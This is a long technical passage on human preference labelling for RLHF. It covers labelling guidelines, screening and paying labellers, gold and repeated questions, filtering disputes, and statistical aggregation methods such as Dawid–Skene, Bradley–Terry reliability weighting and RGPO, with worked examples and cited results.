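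For the remaining prompts, labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities before comparing the two. Overall helpfulness counted most, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity of language were mostly tie-breakers. Under the guidelines, the seriousness of mistakes mattered more than their number. In one example, the prompt asks who won the 2024 European football championship, and a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England but gets both details right.

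Labellers who thought two responses were equally good had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. Two labellers who see no difference therefore always agree, whereas they would agree only half the time if they chose at random. The reward model also learns to score shorter responses slightly higher. This might usefully offset people's attraction to long responses, but it comes from the developer's rule rather than the labellers' judgement.

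The written explanations give a rough idea of whether labellers followed the guidelines. Length was supposed to matter mainly in ties, but 31.2% of explanations contain a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "long". This doesn't prove labellers broke the rule, because "detailed" can also mean that a response covers more of what the user asked for. A developer could read a sample of these explanations to see which meaning is more common.

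Clear guidelines reduce misunderstandings about what "better" means. In *Safe RLHF*, for instance, labellers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the training method, warns that unclear instructions can cause systematic bias as well as poor-quality feedback. But if the guidelines contain a bad rule, labellers who follow it carefully will all give the same wrong answer.

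### Piloting them

A pilot tests the draft instructions on a small scale. A developer might ask ten future labellers to judge the same 50 pairs, then interview them about the pairs they disagreed on. If the labellers understood "helpful" differently, the developer can define the word before paying for thousands of labels.

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines contain two problems that a pilot study could catch. The football example says "Response 1" in one place where it must mean Response 2. The rules for rating preference strength also overlap. A one-point difference in helpfulness can count as either "slightly better" or "better", and a two-point difference as either "better" or "much better". Labellers who agree on how helpful each response is can therefore report different strengths.

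Some questions require too much guesswork from labellers. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked InstructGPT's labellers whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate about how someone might use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

A pilot won't reveal a misunderstanding that everyone shares, including the person who wrote the guidelines. It also can't cover every prompt, so guidelines usually keep changing after work begins. Each label should therefore carry the version of the guidelines that applied to it. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Pooling the two sets of labels would mix answers to different questions.

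### Screening and training labellers

Three projects chose their labellers in very different ways:

| | InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 | A small group produced most of the data | Over 6,400 |
| Main entry requirement | A screening test | Interesting, well-written conversations | Degrees, work experience or fluency for specialist parts |
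| Contact with researchers | Training and a shared chat room | Chat channel and email | Through two contractors |
| Main risk | Labellers who think like the researchers | Good writers who miss factual errors | Qualified people who work carelessly |

InstructGPT's test for applicants mainly measured how closely they agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and about which responses were better, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect their data and set values for their models. Such a test screens out applicants who misunderstand the task, but also some who understand it and have different values from the researchers.

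Bai and colleagues selected labellers by their writing rather than their labels. They invited workers in the United States from Amazon Mechanical Turk, then reviewed the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those who had varied and sophisticated conversations with the model. They expected people who write well to judge well too, and writing was easier to check than choices. They excluded a few people for very poor work, but measured agreement only afterwards and found that it was low.

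*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes this contrast to what the researchers wanted from the labels. In its "extension" model, labellers apply the designers' own standards to more responses than the designers could judge themselves, so it makes sense to select labellers who agree with the designers. In its "evidence" model, which it finds in Bai and colleagues' work, labellers provide independent evidence about what makes a good response, so rejecting people who disagree with the designers would discard some of that evidence.

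The lighter approach is riskier for factual questions, because labellers' independent judgement has little value if they haven't looked at the evidence. Bai and colleagues told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check many facts. The labellers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click.

Training can teach people what to look for. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first dataset in the series that led to HelpSteer3-Preference, about 200 labellers in the United States had to pass an English assessment, take a course on the task and rate 35 sample responses. Rating samples shows whether people can follow the guidelines when they know they are being tested, but not whether they will still do so after several hundred tasks.

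### Gold questions

Developers hide gold questions, such as the faulty leap-year program, among ordinary items and compare labellers' choices with the known answers. Suppose a developer requires at least eight correct answers out of ten. A labeller who is right with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

If $p$ is 60%, the chance of exactly eight correct answers is 12.1%, of nine 4.0%, and of ten 0.6%, or about 17% in total. The table compares this with a longer test that has the same 80% pass mark.

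| How often the labeller is right | Passes with 8 out of 10 | Passes with 32 out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 53% | 30% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

If half of all applicants are right 60% of the time and the other half 90%, about 15% of those who pass the short test will be from the weaker half. Allowing a second attempt raises a weak applicant's chance of passing from 17% to 31%. The longer test screens out nearly all weak applicants but takes four times as long, and applicants whose accuracy falls between the two groups will still pass or fail partly by luck.

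The calculation assumes that every question has a right answer, but contested items don't have one. If half of careful people prefer a 50-word answer about necklaces and half prefer a 350-word one, the answer key only reflects its author's preference.

Including questions of taste can make a test worse, because it then selects for labellers who share the test writer's taste as well as for careful ones. Suppose a careful labeller gets 95% of clear questions right. On a test of ten clear questions with a pass mark of eight, they pass 99% of the time. If three of those questions are replaced with matters of taste on which they agree with the test writer half the time, their chance of passing falls to 74%. An equally careful labeller who always shares the test writer's taste still passes more than 99% of the time.

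Labellers who are already working can learn the same lesson from feedback. If the form marks a labeller "wrong" for preferring the short answer about necklaces, they may choose the long one next time, whatever they think of it. Labellers whose pay or job depends on gold questions have good reason to work out what the questions' author likes. This may suit a developer who wants labellers to apply a house standard, but one who wants to learn what people prefer will collect copies of the author's opinion instead. Agreement between labellers will rise as this happens.

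Gold questions should cover facts, instructions that a response clearly breaks, and differences so large that nearly everyone sees them. Each question catches only the faults it tests for. For example, including a response to the wrong prompt won't catch labellers who skim, because they will still notice the mismatch. Gold questions also need to be replaced regularly, because labellers may learn to recognise reused ones.

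### Assigning the items

If several people label each pair of responses independently, one person's mistake does not decide the final label. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five labels per pair. The order of the responses should also vary between labellers.

Wang and colleagues checked whether labellers favoured one side overall. On their scale from −3 to 3, the average label was −0.003, or almost no preference. In the coding part, the average was −0.128, a slight lean towards Response 1. With 8,857 pairs, that is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. Labellers may have favoured the first response, or stronger models may have written it more often. Even when the average is near zero, individual labellers could favour one side, because people who always click left and people who always click right cancel out.

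How a developer divides the work also determines how much it can learn about each labeller. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs after filtering, and three to five labels for each would be roughly 120,000 to 200,000 labels. That is about 19 to 32 for each of the 6,400 labellers, not counting pairs that the researchers removed. Some people presumably did far more than others, but the typical labeller's record is probably too short to assess. A small group, as in Bai and colleagues' project, leaves longer records, but a few people's tastes then have a large influence on the model.

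When a project uses more than one contractor, all of them should judge some of the same items. The labellers at HelpSteer3-Preference's two contractors differed in how strongly they preferred one response to the other. If both contractors had labelled the same few hundred pairs, the researchers could have seen whether the contractors or the prompts caused the difference.

### Repeated and reworded items

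Repeating items measures self-consistency without an answer key, so it works for contested items too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this check with an expert who judges the same items as the labeller. In their mathematical model, a labeller pays attention to a share $\eta$ of items and flips a coin on the rest. For either check, the chance that the two labels match is

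$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ depends on the check. For an expert check, $c$ is large when the labeller and expert both have strong preferences for the same responses. For repeats, it is large when an attentive labeller rarely changes their answer.

The table applies the formula to two labellers, one who is always attentive and one who is attentive to 80% of items. In the first two rows, the split is the chance that an attentive person, including the expert, chooses each response. The last row uses the 68.0% self-consistency found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and assumes that all the participants in that study were always attentive.

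| Check | Matches, always attentive | Matches, 80% attentive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close pairs (70% to 30%) | 58.0% | 56.4% | 1.6 points |
| Expert, clear pairs (95% to 5%) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 8.1 points |
| Repeats, answers change 1% of the time | 99.0% | 89.2% | 9.8 points |
| Repeats, answers change 32% of the time | 68.0% | 64.4% | 3.6 points |

When two responses are close in quality, an expert checking the labels can hardly tell a good labeller from a poor one, because even attentive people often disagree. Liu and colleagues estimate that for three of four preference datasets, an inspector would have to check 100 to 500 labels per labeller to tell the good from the poor with reasonable confidence. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the inspector knows what share of people would prefer each response. A company with that much expert time available might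 as well have the experts do the labelling, though it would then need a way to check their work.

Repeats do much better in their simulations, but this depends on attentive labellers nearly always giving the same answer again. The last row of the table shows how far the advantage shrinks if they don't. The model also assumes that careless labellers choose at random, so it misses a weakness of repeats. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one will give the same answer both times. Swapping the sides on the second showing doesn't catch this, though it does catch people who always click left.

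Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items in separate sessions, so that labellers have time to forget their first answer. They accept that checking every item would cost too much, but argue that even a small set of repeats is informative. Fifty repeats per person would measure an 80% self-consistency rate to within about 11 percentage points, which is too imprecise to justify dismissing someone who falls slightly short. Pooling the repeats from hundreds of labellers gives a much more precise estimate of how stable the whole dataset is.

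Reworded items can show that people are reacting to the wording, but only if the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise the test will penalise labellers who noticed a difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, rather than reworded items, to find out whether people understand "helpful" differently. They also note that inconsistency persists among labellers who pass attention checks, so attention checks don't replace the other checks.

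Chatbot companies can't easily use gold questions or repeats when ordinary users compare two responses to their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes having a stronger and a weaker model write the two responses. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, a user who chooses it only 50% of the time may be clicking at random. The method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model's responses equally often. A careful user whose unusual requests suit the weaker model would look inattentive, and a filter would discard feedback that could show where the stronger model falls short.

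### Review by a second person

Reviewers can catch problems that labels alone don't show, such as an explanation that praises the rejected response. For the 2023 HelpSteer dataset, the contractor had at least two people review every rating, and NVIDIA then did its own checks. The client's own checks matter because a contractor that wants its work accepted has an incentive to approve it.

A reviewer who sees the original label may defer to it, much as labellers in the fact-checking experiments relied too heavily on an AI verdict. The reviewer can avoid this by judging the pair before looking at the label. Review is faster when labellers record their evidence. HelpSteer3-Preference allowed labellers to search the web but told them to leave links out of their explanations, so anyone verifying a claim had to search again.

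### Pay and incentives

Per-task pay rewards speed. A labeller paid $1 per pair would make $15 an hour if reading carefully takes four minutes, and $30 an hour if skimming takes two. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't directly reward careful reading. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the datasets.

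Fining labellers when they disagree with a reviewer is a poor way to discourage skimming. Suppose the reviewer checks one pair in ten and disagrees with 40% of a skimmer's labels and 25% of a careful reader's. To make skimming no more profitable than careful reading, the fine would have to be about $18 per disagreement. The careful reader's pay would then fall from $15 an hour to about $8, mostly because of pairs on which reasonable people differ.

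Liu and colleagues use their model to compare two ways of rewarding quality. One pays a fixed bonus to labellers who pass a test, such as matching themselves on 45 of 50 repeats. The other raises pay steadily with the share of matches. They measure how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could see each labeller's effort directly. With $n$ checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to

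$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \ \text{ for the bonus} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for steady pay}$$

Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with the bonus, and to 25% with steady pay. The bonus motivates people near the pass mark, but someone safely above it gains little by trying harder, and someone far below it may give up. With fewer checks, pay also depends more on luck, and labellers who dislike uncertain pay want more money to accept it. If they cared only about their average pay, the steady scheme would work perfectly however few items the company checked.

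These proofs and simulations by Liu and colleagues show how two payment rules perform if labellers respond to money as the model assumes. A company would have to test the rules on working labellers before relying on the figures. The choice of check matters more when pay depends on it. If labellers earn more for matching their earlier answers, they can most easily earn the maximum by always choosing the shorter response. A safer scheme would combine repeated questions with factual gold questions and occasional review, so that no single shortcut passes all three checks.

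### Resolving disputes

HelpSteer3-Preference's filter kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than two points. It also dropped any pair that at least one labeller had marked as having no valid response. The rules can have odd results:

| Labels | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 2, 2 | All three | Dropped, because the labels differ by four points |
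| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Response 2 is better, with perfect agreement |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, "neither is valid" | None | Dropped |

In the first row, a third of the labellers preferred Response 1, and the pair is removed. In the second, two fifths preferred it, and the pair is kept as if everyone had agreed. The outcomes differ only because the researchers collected different numbers of labels. Under the last rule, one labeller's mistake can remove a good pair. If each of five labellers chose "neither is valid" by mistake 2% of the time, nearly 10% of good pairs would be lost.

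The filter prevents one careless person among four or five from spoiling a label, and the remaining pairs give a reward model a clearer training signal. But it also discards minority opinions, correct answers that only one expert knew, and many of the pairs that would show where people disagree.

A slower alternative is to ask another person to read both sides' explanations. This reviewer can correct the label if one side missed a factual error, or mark the pair as contested and keep both judgements if the two sides want different things. If labellers discuss a pair, their original labels should stay on record. A developer who still wants a single answer for each pair can weight the labels statistically.

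### Feedback and drift

Labellers often notice problems first. Bai and colleagues' labellers reported that some models took longer to respond, which reduced their earnings, so the researchers raised their pay. OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions about InstructGPT in a shared chat room. Exchanges like these can clear up a misunderstanding within a day, but an answer in a chat room also creates a new rule. Unless researchers add it to the guidelines, labellers who missed the conversation will keep following the old one.

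Labels can also drift over months, even if the rules stay the same. Bai and colleagues say their group of labellers changed and probably improved during the project, which made it harder to tell how much their weekly updates had helped. People who did the task many times may also have started having more unusual conversations. When a later comparison of models showed smaller differences than an earlier one, the researchers thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text. They also suggested that the labellers had changed, or had come to expect more after working with better models.

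To measure drift, a developer can set aside a few hundred pairs of responses and have a random sample of current labellers judge them every month. If the share who choose the longer response rises from 55% to 65% on 400 pairs, the rise is unlikely to be chance. The responses are the same, so the change must come from the labellers, their instructions or their working conditions. This check can't show whether the original 55% was right. Guidelines can also become outdated as facts change, which is why HelpSteer3-Preference told labellers to judge responses by what was true in July 2024.

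### Deliberate sabotage

Most quality checks are meant to catch careless or confused labellers. Someone who wants to steer an AI model on one subject, such as a political topic, could work carefully on everything else and pass every check. Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis that bad labels are random, though they mention a 2024 model in which labellers misreport their preferences to shift the combined result in their favour.

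Developers can limit the damage by assigning items at random, capping how many labels one person contributes, and collecting several independent labels for sensitive topics. If 5% of labellers were saboteurs, they would form a majority in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three. That calculation fails if a coordinated group joins in large numbers or if the contractor itself is compromised. Developers can also look for people whose labels differ from others' in one direction on one subject, but an honest minority would show the same pattern, so someone should investigate before removing anyone's labels.

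### What each check leaves open

| Fault | Useful check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Pilot and interviews | A misunderstanding that everyone shares |
| Missing knowledge | Qualifications, rules for skipping, factual gold questions | Mistakes that the author of the test doesn't know about either |
| Guessing or fatigue | Hidden gold questions and repeats | People who use the same shortcut every time |
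| Always choosing one side | Different orders, repeats with the sides swapped | Shortcuts based on length or tone |
| Surface bias | Pairs that differ in only one feature | Whether the preference is a mistake or a real taste |
| No settled preference | Reworded items and a "no preference" option | Stable habits that don't reflect an opinion |
| Use of a chatbot | Bans, technical controls, review of explanations | A chatbot's choice explained in the labeller's own words |
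| Drift | The same pairs judged every month | A standard that was wrong from the start |
| Sabotage | Random assignment and limits on each person's share | A coordinated group that passes the tests |

### What a dataset should publish

Outsiders can judge these gaps only if developers describe how they collected the labels. *Decoding Alignment* could report that 53% of InstructGPT's labellers were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States and about 75% were under 35. For GPT-4 and later OpenAI models, it found no further information about hiring or preparation.

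HelpSteer3-Preference published much more, including a table of where its labellers lived. It reports labellers from 77 countries and regions, but the table shows that 85% of those who worked on the general part of the dataset were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The true number of places is slightly lower than 77, because the table lists Britain and Greece under two codes each.

A dataset that people can check should include:

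- every version of the guidelines, with dates and any answers that changed the rules;
- how the project recruited, tested, trained and paid labellers, and how many applicants it rejected;
- labellers' countries, languages and relevant qualifications, separately for each part of the data;
- every individual label, with a code for the labeller, the date, the time taken and the order of the responses;
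- results from gold questions, repeated items and reworded items;
- the number of labels and pairs removed by each rule, with agreement before and after;
- the removed pairs themselves, where privacy and safety allow.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets usually lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or dates needed to look for non-attitudes. Developers can't add most of this information once the labellers have left, so they have to plan for it before collecting labels. They also have to protect labellers' anonymity. A program can recognise a person from about 50 written explanations, so replacing names with codes may not be enough if a labeller has also written for other datasets. Labellers should know this before they agree to the release of their explanations. If they don't consent, the developer could publish the labels without the explanations.

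## Combining labels and estimating each labeller's reliability

When several people label the same pair of responses, a developer usually has to turn their answers into one label before training. The simplest way is a majority vote. If the pair has a right answer, and each labeller finds it with probability $p$ independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

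The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. When $p$ is 75%, each term is about 42%, and they add up to about 84%. The table shows how much of this gain remains when labellers make the same mistakes.

| Labels per pair | Independent errors | Some misleading pairs | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% | 75% |
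| 5 | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| 7 | 93% | 80% | 75% |

In the column with misleading pairs, labellers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 15% of the time on the misleading fifth, perhaps because the wrong response there is better written. With more votes, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the misleading pairs, so accuracy levels off at about 80%. The crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences for Google DeepMind came close to this pattern.

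### More labels or more pairs?

A developer who can afford five labels can collect all five on one pair or one on each of five pairs. The flip formula allows a rough comparison because, on close pairs, a label with flip rate $e$ carries $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information as a clean one. A label that is right 75% of the time is therefore worth a quarter of a clean label, and five pairs with one such label each are worth 1.25 clean labels. A majority vote of five has a flip rate of about 10%, so one pair with five labels is worth only 0.63 clean labels. The comparison assumes random errors and a reward model that can pool evidence from similar pairs.

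Experiments on other labelling tasks gave similar results. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 items with one label each against 4,000 items with three labels and a majority vote. It tested three models on four tasks, including spotting offensive statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote always did worse. Averaged over the models, it scored 80.4 on offensive statements, compared with 81.5 for single labels, and 56.9 on the sentence task, compared with 58.7.

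As a compromise, the same researchers collected one label for each of 10,000 items, trained a model, and then collected two more labels for the 1,000 items whose labels the model fitted worst. This scored 81.6 and 59.1 on those two tasks, only slightly better than single labels throughout. These models are old and the tasks weren't preference comparisons, but newer theory partly supports this finding. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that labelling more items can be better when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

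Test data can need many more labels per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the number of raters per item needed to make a comparison between two models statistically reliable. When the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for one set of safety ratings and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings.

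A developer could also collect extra labels for items that divide people, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends. Those items are hard to find in advance. In that paper's experiments, models often underestimated disagreement on the items where people took opposite sides.

Some overlap is necessary in any case, because a developer can't compare labellers who never judge the same pair.

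### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful labeller and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate who makes more mistakes without an answer key:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rate by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Work out the true labels again, giving more weight to labellers with lower error rates.
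4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Here is one round with three labellers and five pairs:

| Pair | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Majority | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A (80%) |
| 2 | B | A | B | B | B (80%) |
| 3 | B | B | A | B | B (80%) |
| 4 | A | B | A | A | A (80%) |
| 5 | A | B | B | B | A (64%) |

Labeller 1 matches the majority on four pairs out of five, so their estimated accuracy is 80%. Labellers 2 and 3 each match it on three, which gives 60%. On pair 5, if A is the true label, Labeller 1 was right and the others were wrong. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If B is the true label, the chance of these answers is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. Assuming that A and B were equally likely to begin with, the probability of A is

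$$\frac{0.128}{0.128 + 0.072} = 64\%$$

The estimated label for pair 5 has changed to A, although two of the three people chose B. In the next round, the estimates for Labellers 2 and 3 fall to 47%, which is worse than guessing. With more rounds, the estimate for Labeller 1 approaches 100%. Five pairs are far too few to justify that confidence, since Labeller 1 may have been lucky in matching the others.

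This example gives each labeller a single accuracy. The full method gives each one a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each possible true label. It can represent someone who recognises good responses but often calls a clear difference a tie. The probability that the true label is $t$ is then

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_j$ is labeller $j$'s answer, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the chance that labeller $j$ gives that answer when the truth is $t$. With $L$ possible labels, each labeller's matrix $C^{(j)}$ has $L(L-1)$ free numbers to estimate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that estimating this many often leads to overfitting on small datasets. A six-step scale like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference would require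 30 numbers per labeller, but that dataset's labellers gave only about 19 to 32 labels each on average.

The method also ignores differences in difficulty, so someone who gets mostly close pairs can look less accurate than someone who gets easy ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is

$$\sigma(\alpha_j \beta_i)$$

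where $\alpha_j$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_i$ is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1.

Dawid–Skene helps most when some labellers are wrong more often than right. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve labellers, including two of this kind. With five labels per item, a majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre labellers replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The gain could be smaller for preference labels, because each simulated labeller gave hundreds of labels and every item had a true answer.

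### Reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid–Skene treats each pair separately. The Bradley–Terry model can instead learn response scores and labeller reliability together:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The parameter $\gamma_k$ is labeller $k$'s sensitivity to the difference in scores. If A is one point better than B, a labeller with $\gamma_k = 2$ chooses A 88% of the time, and one with $\gamma_k = 0.2$ chooses it only 55% of the time. A labeller with $\gamma_k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $\gamma_k$ tends to pick the worse response.

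*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that fitting this model gives less weight to labellers with a low $\gamma_k$, because their choices are nearly random. On a close pair, the information in a label grows with the square of $\gamma_k$, so one label from the more sensitive person above carries about as much information as 100 from the other.

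The fit needs an extra rule to fix the scale, because doubling every $\gamma_k$ and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. It also needs a way to stop a few labels from moving a labeller's estimated reliability too far. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotion, uses a related model in which reliability runs from 0 to 1 and has a prior with a mean of 0.83. If a labeller were known to have got 10 labels right and 10 wrong, that prior would put their reliability at 0.63 instead of 0.50. After 100 right and 100 wrong, it would be 0.52. The paper cautions that the fitted value is the model's estimate, not a measured accuracy.

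A single number also can't describe the reliability of someone who judges code well and poetry badly. A 2026 statistical review, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the textbook, notes that the usual model keeps each labeller's parameter fixed across contexts. E³mo-Bench estimates a separate reliability for each emotional dimension, but this leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

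### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues applied Dawid–Skene to preference training in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They reduced every judgement to A, B or a tie, estimated a confusion matrix for each labeller, inferred the most probable label for each pair, and discarded the pairs labelled as ties. In training, a 5–0 vote among equally reliable labellers gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

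The table shows the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two automated tests, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard. Both compare a model's responses with those of older GPT-4 models.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| MultiPref, ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| MultiPref, DPO with RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
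| HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO with RGPO | 31.8% | 36.7% |

Across two language models, three training methods and both datasets, RGPO raised 32 of the 36 reported scores. On HelpSteer2, though, ordinary training had made the model worse than it was before training, so much of the reported improvement only reversed that decline.

The gain may also depend less on estimating labellers' reliability than the method's name suggests. On MultiPref, weighting pairs by agreement without the Dawid–Skene step did about as well as ordinary DPO. The Dawid–Skene step alone gave 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.4% on Arena-Hard, but it also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed many contested pairs from training. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs on which labellers had reported the least confidence, Arena-Hard rose to nearly the same score,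 45.2%. AlpacaEval 2 reached only 36.1%, so estimating reliability may have helped on that benchmark. Removing the same number of pairs by vote count alone would be a closer comparison.

MultiPref suits the method because it identifies its 227 labellers. According to *ResponseRank*, each pair has two labels from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Each person supplied about 184 labels on average, but some supplied very few, and Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest reliability scores to this shortage of labels.

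HelpSteer2 has no record of who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in an item's list of labels as one labeller. This reduced about 1,000 labellers to six, with "Labeller 3" being whoever gave the third label for each item. The researchers found different scoring patterns at the six positions and took this as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But the patterns could have another cause. For instance, if a developer requests extra labels mainly for difficult items, the later positions will look less reliable whoever fills them. The HelpSteer2 results are evidence about the training procedure, but they can't show that it identified the unreliable people.

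### Estimating the quality of users' labels

Dawid–Skene can't work with ordinary chatbot users, because each user judges responses to their own prompts. Cai and Li's pairing of a stronger model with a weaker one avoids the need for shared items. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

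When $\mu$ is 74%, a user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The choices alone aren't enough to estimate both $\mu$ and attentiveness, because a 60% rate could come from a fully attentive user when $\mu$ is 60%, or from a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 when $\mu$ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and each user's own level, much as Dawid–Skene alternates between estimating labels and error rates.

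Tests of the method used 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and coin flips supplied the rest. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the same model wrote both responses, since attentive and careless users then looked alike. Stricter filters eventually removed too much data.

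Because the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on people. Individual estimates are also rough. With 50 choices and $\mu$ at 74%, the standard error for a half-attentive user is about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wider gap between the models would make the estimates more precise, but Cai and Li note that very weak rejected responses can make DPO training less effective.

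### When a minority looks unreliable

All the methods that compare labellers with each other rate labellers as more reliable when they match the estimated true label. That estimate starts from what most people chose, so people who consistently hold a minority view can look careless.

Take ten labellers who each judge the same 200 pairs. Half the pairs turn on facts, and everyone is right about them 95% of the time. The other half turn on how blunt a chatbot should be. Seven labellers prefer the blunt response and three prefer the gentle one, and each person follows their own preference 95% of the time. Dawid–Skene begins with the majority vote, which nearly always favours bluntness on the second kind of pair. The estimated accuracies are then

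$$\text{majority: } 95\% \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{95\% + 5\%}{2} = 50\%$$

An accuracy of 50% is the same as guessing, so the method now ignores labels from the three people who prefer gentleness, even on the factual pairs, which they judge as accurately as everyone else. Suppose these three and two of the other seven judge a new pair about bluntness. The three choose the gentle response and the two choose the blunt one. Each label for the blunt response multiplies its odds by 19, so the method gives it a probability of 361/362, or 99.7%. A simple majority vote would have picked the gentle response.

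*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overconfidence in real data. It applied Dawid–Skene to safety judgements from 123 people, each of whom had labelled nearly every item. For 98% of the items, the method gave one label a probability above 99%. With ten labels per item, the uncertainty in plain vote shares had a correlation of 0.63 with the disagreement among all the raters, compared with 0.23 for the uncertainty from Dawid–Skene. Dawid–Skene is designed to find one true label for each item, and doing so removed the information about how people differed.

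Huang and colleagues describe their estimated preference as a statistical summary that needn't be the one correct answer. That description is reasonable, but their method still gives less weight to labellers who depart from the summary.

A developer can measure reliability without relying on agreement with the majority. Gold questions about facts would give all ten labellers in the example the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting people by how stable their answers are over time and when the wording or order changes. Liu and colleagues favour repeating items, which also doesn't penalise an unusual preference but can't detect people who always use the same shortcut.

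### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Better weights still produce one answer per pair. When people want different things, a developer may prefer to keep their answers apart, which requires more data:

| Approach | What it keeps | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the distribution of labels | How many people prefer each response | Several independent labels per pair | Fewer pairs for the same budget |
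| Score responses by person or group | Who prefers each response | Labeller codes or group membership, and many labels for each | Privacy, and weak estimates for small groups |
| Apply an explicit voting rule | Everyone's answers until the final decision | Rankings, ratings or acceptability judgements of the same responses | Someone must choose and defend the rule |

The simplest way to train on a distribution of labels is to use vote shares, so a 3–1 vote becomes a 75% label. With only a few votes, the share is a poor estimate of how people in general are split. For example, if people are evenly split on a pair, four labellers will still all agree one time in eight.

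Kohli measured how many labels are enough, using pairs of sentences that 100 people had each classified in one of three ways. Using all 100 labels was better than using one majority label, and the table shows how much of that improvement remained with fewer labels.

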